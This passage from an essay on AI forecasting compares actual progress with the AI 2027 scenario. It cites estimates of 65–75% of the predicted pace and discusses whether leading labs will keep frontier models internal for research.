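Overall progress has been slower than in the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised this to about 75% based on preliminary data. A forecast can be wrong about speed and still right about lags, because the leader and its followers may all be slower than expected. But the slower pace, counted from the scenario's publication, moves the expected arrival of a model like Agent-2 from January 2027 to August 2027 at 75% of the predicted pace, or to December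 2027 at 65%.

It is therefore still unclear whether a leader will, as predicted, withhold a model mainly to use it for research. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are already debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. *AI 2027* implies that such models will stay internal until a competitor is about to sell something similar, while Patel's reasoning implies that they may stay internal even then.
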